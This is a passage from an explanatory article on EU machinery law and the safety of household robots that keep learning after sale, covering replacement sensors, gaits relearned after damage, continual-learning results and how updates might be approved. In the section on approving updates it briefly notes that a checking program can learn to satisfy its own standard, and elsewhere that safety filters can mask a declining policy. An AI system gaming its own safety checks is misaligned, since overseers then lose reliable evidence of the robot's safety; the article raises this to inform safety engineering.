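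### A replacement force sensor

The robot's wrist has a force sensor that stops the arm when it presses against somebody. If the sensor fails and someone replaces it, the legal result depends on the new part and on who fits it.

| Repair | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Anyone fits an identical sensor from the robot's manufacturer | The regulation excludes the spare part, and the robot's original assessment stands |
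| A repair shop fits a different sensor, and no new guard is needed | Probably not a substantial modification, even if the risk rises |
| A repair shop fits a different sensor and has to connect a new protective device to the safety controls | Substantial modification, so the shop takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| The owner does the same to their own robot | The owner has no manufacturer's duties |
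| The robot fits the different sensor itself | Unclear |

The second row is the most worrying. As an invented example, suppose the new sensor responds 0.05 seconds later than the old one and the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second. The arm travels 1.25 cm further before it stops. If its force on the person rises by 10 newtons per centimetre, it presses 12.5 newtons harder. The shop may be able to fix this by slowing the arm, which needs no new guard, but under the definition it has no duty to check for the problem. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from a Dutch industry association, stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation for such changes, but it does not cover consumers' do-it-yourself machinery.

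An identical sensor can also be unsafe if someone fits it badly. The regulation requires designers to let users test safety functions where applicable, so a manufacturer could program the robot not to run until it passes a force test.

### A gait learned after damage

In the third case, the robot damages a knee and learns to limp, much as the six-legged robot did. The regulation requires designers to ensure that a hardware fault doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A robot could meet this requirement by sitting down, so the rule gives designers no reason to keep it walking.

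If the manufacturer didn't plan for the robot to relearn its gait, the limp could meet the definition of a substantial modification. It increases the risk of a fall and may require extra measures "to ensure the stability" of the machine, which is part of the definition's third condition. But no person carried out the change. If the manufacturer did plan for relearning, the limp isn't a substantial modification, and the manufacturer should have assessed the hazards of limping before sale. It could do this for a few common kinds of damage, but not for every combination of bent, loose and broken joints.

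The limp may also take the robot outside its movement space. A leg that swings out sideways needs a wider path, so in a narrow hallway the foot could hit somebody the old gait would have missed. The manufacturer could limit where the robot's body can go, whatever its gait, and have the robot stop when it can't stay within those limits.

### Which safety evidence survives

The legal question is whether a change requires a new assessment, but engineers also have to work out which earlier tests still provide evidence about the robot. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update and releasing it. Accepting an update means keeping it so that later learning builds on it. Releasing it means allowing a robot to use it in the physical world, under stated conditions and safeguards.

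A company might accept a policy because it folds towels better, then release it only in a test home. It might also release a policy for restricted trials before deciding whether to accept it. A higher score doesn't justify release by itself, even if it comes from an independent judge, because the new policy may fold more towels but also move faster near people. Being safer than the last policy isn't enough either if the last one was unsafe.

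Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot is placed on the market only once, and its assessment takes place before then. The manufacturer has to correct a robot that no longer complies, but it doesn't need new permission to release each planned policy update.

Zhou and colleagues argue that engineers should assess the policy, the sensors' software, the failure detector and the backup controller together. A detector like SAFE needs recalibration after the policy changes, because it relies on the policy's internal features. If a backup controller was trained to catch the robot when it stumbles at 0.5 metres per second, and a new policy makes the robot walk at 0.8 metres per second, the controller has to take over in situations that were not in its training. Its earlier rescue rate is then no longer good evidence of how well it will work.

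The table applies this reasoning to the household robot.

| Earlier evidence | After a new policy | After a different force sensor | After a new gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force at which the arm stops | Holds if a separate, fixed limit controls it | Test again | Test again while the robot walks |
| Stopping distance at a given speed | Holds if the brakes and the load are the same | Holds unless the sensor triggers the stop | Measure again |
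| Failure detector's false-alarm rate | Recalibrate | Recalibrate if the policy uses the sensor | Recalibrate |
| Backup controller's rescue rate | Test again | Test again if the controller uses the sensor | Test again |

A safety filter can hide a decline in the policy. If the filter has to block twice as many dangerous movements after an update, the household may notice no difference until the filter misses one. Zhou and colleagues therefore want logs to separate the movements the policy proposed from those the robot made. They also warn against raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interruptions, since this can make a robot look safer when it has become less safe.

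When a robot goes back to an earlier policy, the evidence from that policy's original tests may no longer apply. If the floor has become more slippery or a joint has worn, the policy is running in different conditions from those in which engineers tested it.

### Remembering the skill but not the caution

Neural networks tend to lose older skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether methods that prevent forgetting also preserve safe behaviour. A four-legged robot called Ant had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained two legs. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way.

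One of the methods they tested, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. It adds this penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

(λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, Fᵢ measures how much the parameter mattered for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps preserve whatever behavior the robot learned before, including any speeding. A second version, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

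The table compares both with plain PPO, which has neither feature. Forgetting is the share of its performance gains on an earlier task that the robot has lost when it returns to that task. The safety cost counts speeding for Ant and the tilt of the mug for the arm, so the two costs are not comparable.

| Method | Ant: forgetting | Ant: safety cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost | Arm: tasks completed |
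|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.022 | 9,181 | 0.440 | 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 0.008 | 11,062 | 0.366 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 0.051 | 312 | 0.070 | 25,014 | 14% |

EWC reduced forgetting on both robots. The safety cost rose somewhat, but the results varied so much between runs that the rise may be due to chance. Safe EWC made both robots much safer, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, so it was safer partly because it got little done.

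Another method, CPO, learned to avoid tipping the mug fairly well, but began tipping it more when the task changed from the tap to the button. This happened again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug never changed. A household robot could pass a test of its old skills after an update and still have become less safe around people. Its tests would need to measure safety separately from skill, in both old and new conditions, and begin immediately after the update, since a long-term average could hide a short burst of accidents.

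The robots were simulated, and the software sent the learning method a signal when the task had changed. The test was also harsh, because the speed limit conflicted directly with the reward for running fast. Still, many household tasks involve a similar conflict, because a robot that hurries gets more done.

### What the robot standards cover

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to meet general legal requirements. If the EU has listed a standard under the regulation, a robot that follows it counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. As of April, the Commission had not published its first list of these standards, according to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026). In August, EUROGIP reported that no listed standards for AI were available under the regulation.

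Two existing standards come closest to covering household robots. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that help people move and robots that carry people. It requires designers to deal with hazards from a robot's wrong decisions. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them, including those where people work beside the robots, but it excludes consumer products.

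Neither standard seems to contain specific requirements for a robot that keeps learning after sale. An engineer can use them to choose a force limit or design a protective stop, but not to decide which tests to repeat after an update. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Approving each update or approving the process

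An outside body could hardly approve every update. If 10,000 robots each learned their own new policy every night, they would produce 3.65 million versions a year. The alternative is to approve the process that produces and tests the updates.

The Machinery Regulation already allows something like both for learned safety functions. A notified body can examine one example of a design, and the manufacturer must then return to that body with any later changes that could affect safety. Or the body can approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system for designing, building and testing its products. The second route suits frequent updates much better, but it is unclear from the regulation whether a quality system can cover training in customers' homes.

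Manufacturers have mostly argued about duplicated assessments. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the July change because it spares machinery companies from separate assessments under two laws. The association estimates that these would have cost a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in the first year. This argument doesn't concern updates, but companies that object to two assessments would presumably object far more to a new one after every nightly update.

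There are precedents for approving a process. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI medical device and testing the changes. Changes within the plan then need no new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. However, the Commission does not have to carry that rule over into the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers of learning robots may lose the clearest EU text on the subject.

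Zhou and colleagues give safety engineers' reasons for not relying on the process alone. They want evidence for the complete updated system before each release, partly because a checking program can learn to satisfy its own standard. Small risks also add up over many updates:

P(harm in K updates) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

where δ is the highest probability of harm for each update. If each nightly update has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an injury before the next one, the limit for a year is 3.65%. To keep the risk below 1% over ten years, each update would need a limit of about 1 in 365,000. Showing this by direct testing would take more than a million days of robot operation without an injury, for every update.

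Some mathematical methods might reduce the need for such tests. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a method for calculating, before a policy learns anything further, a range of parameter values within which it keeps its earlier safe behaviour. Updates that stay within this range need no new proof for the old task. So far the method works only when engineers can list every safety-critical situation, which nobody can do for a kitchen.

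A reasonable compromise would be for an outside body to approve the process, the fixed limits and the release tests. Every update would then have to pass those tests, run automatically, before it reaches a home. Changes to the safety filter, the robot's body or the permitted tasks would go back to the outside body. This arrangement would work poorly for a gait learned after damage, because the damage may be unique and the robot has to move before anyone can test the result. Here the manufacturer could seek approval only for the robot lowering itself safely to the floor, which the manufacturer can test on many damaged robots before sales begin.
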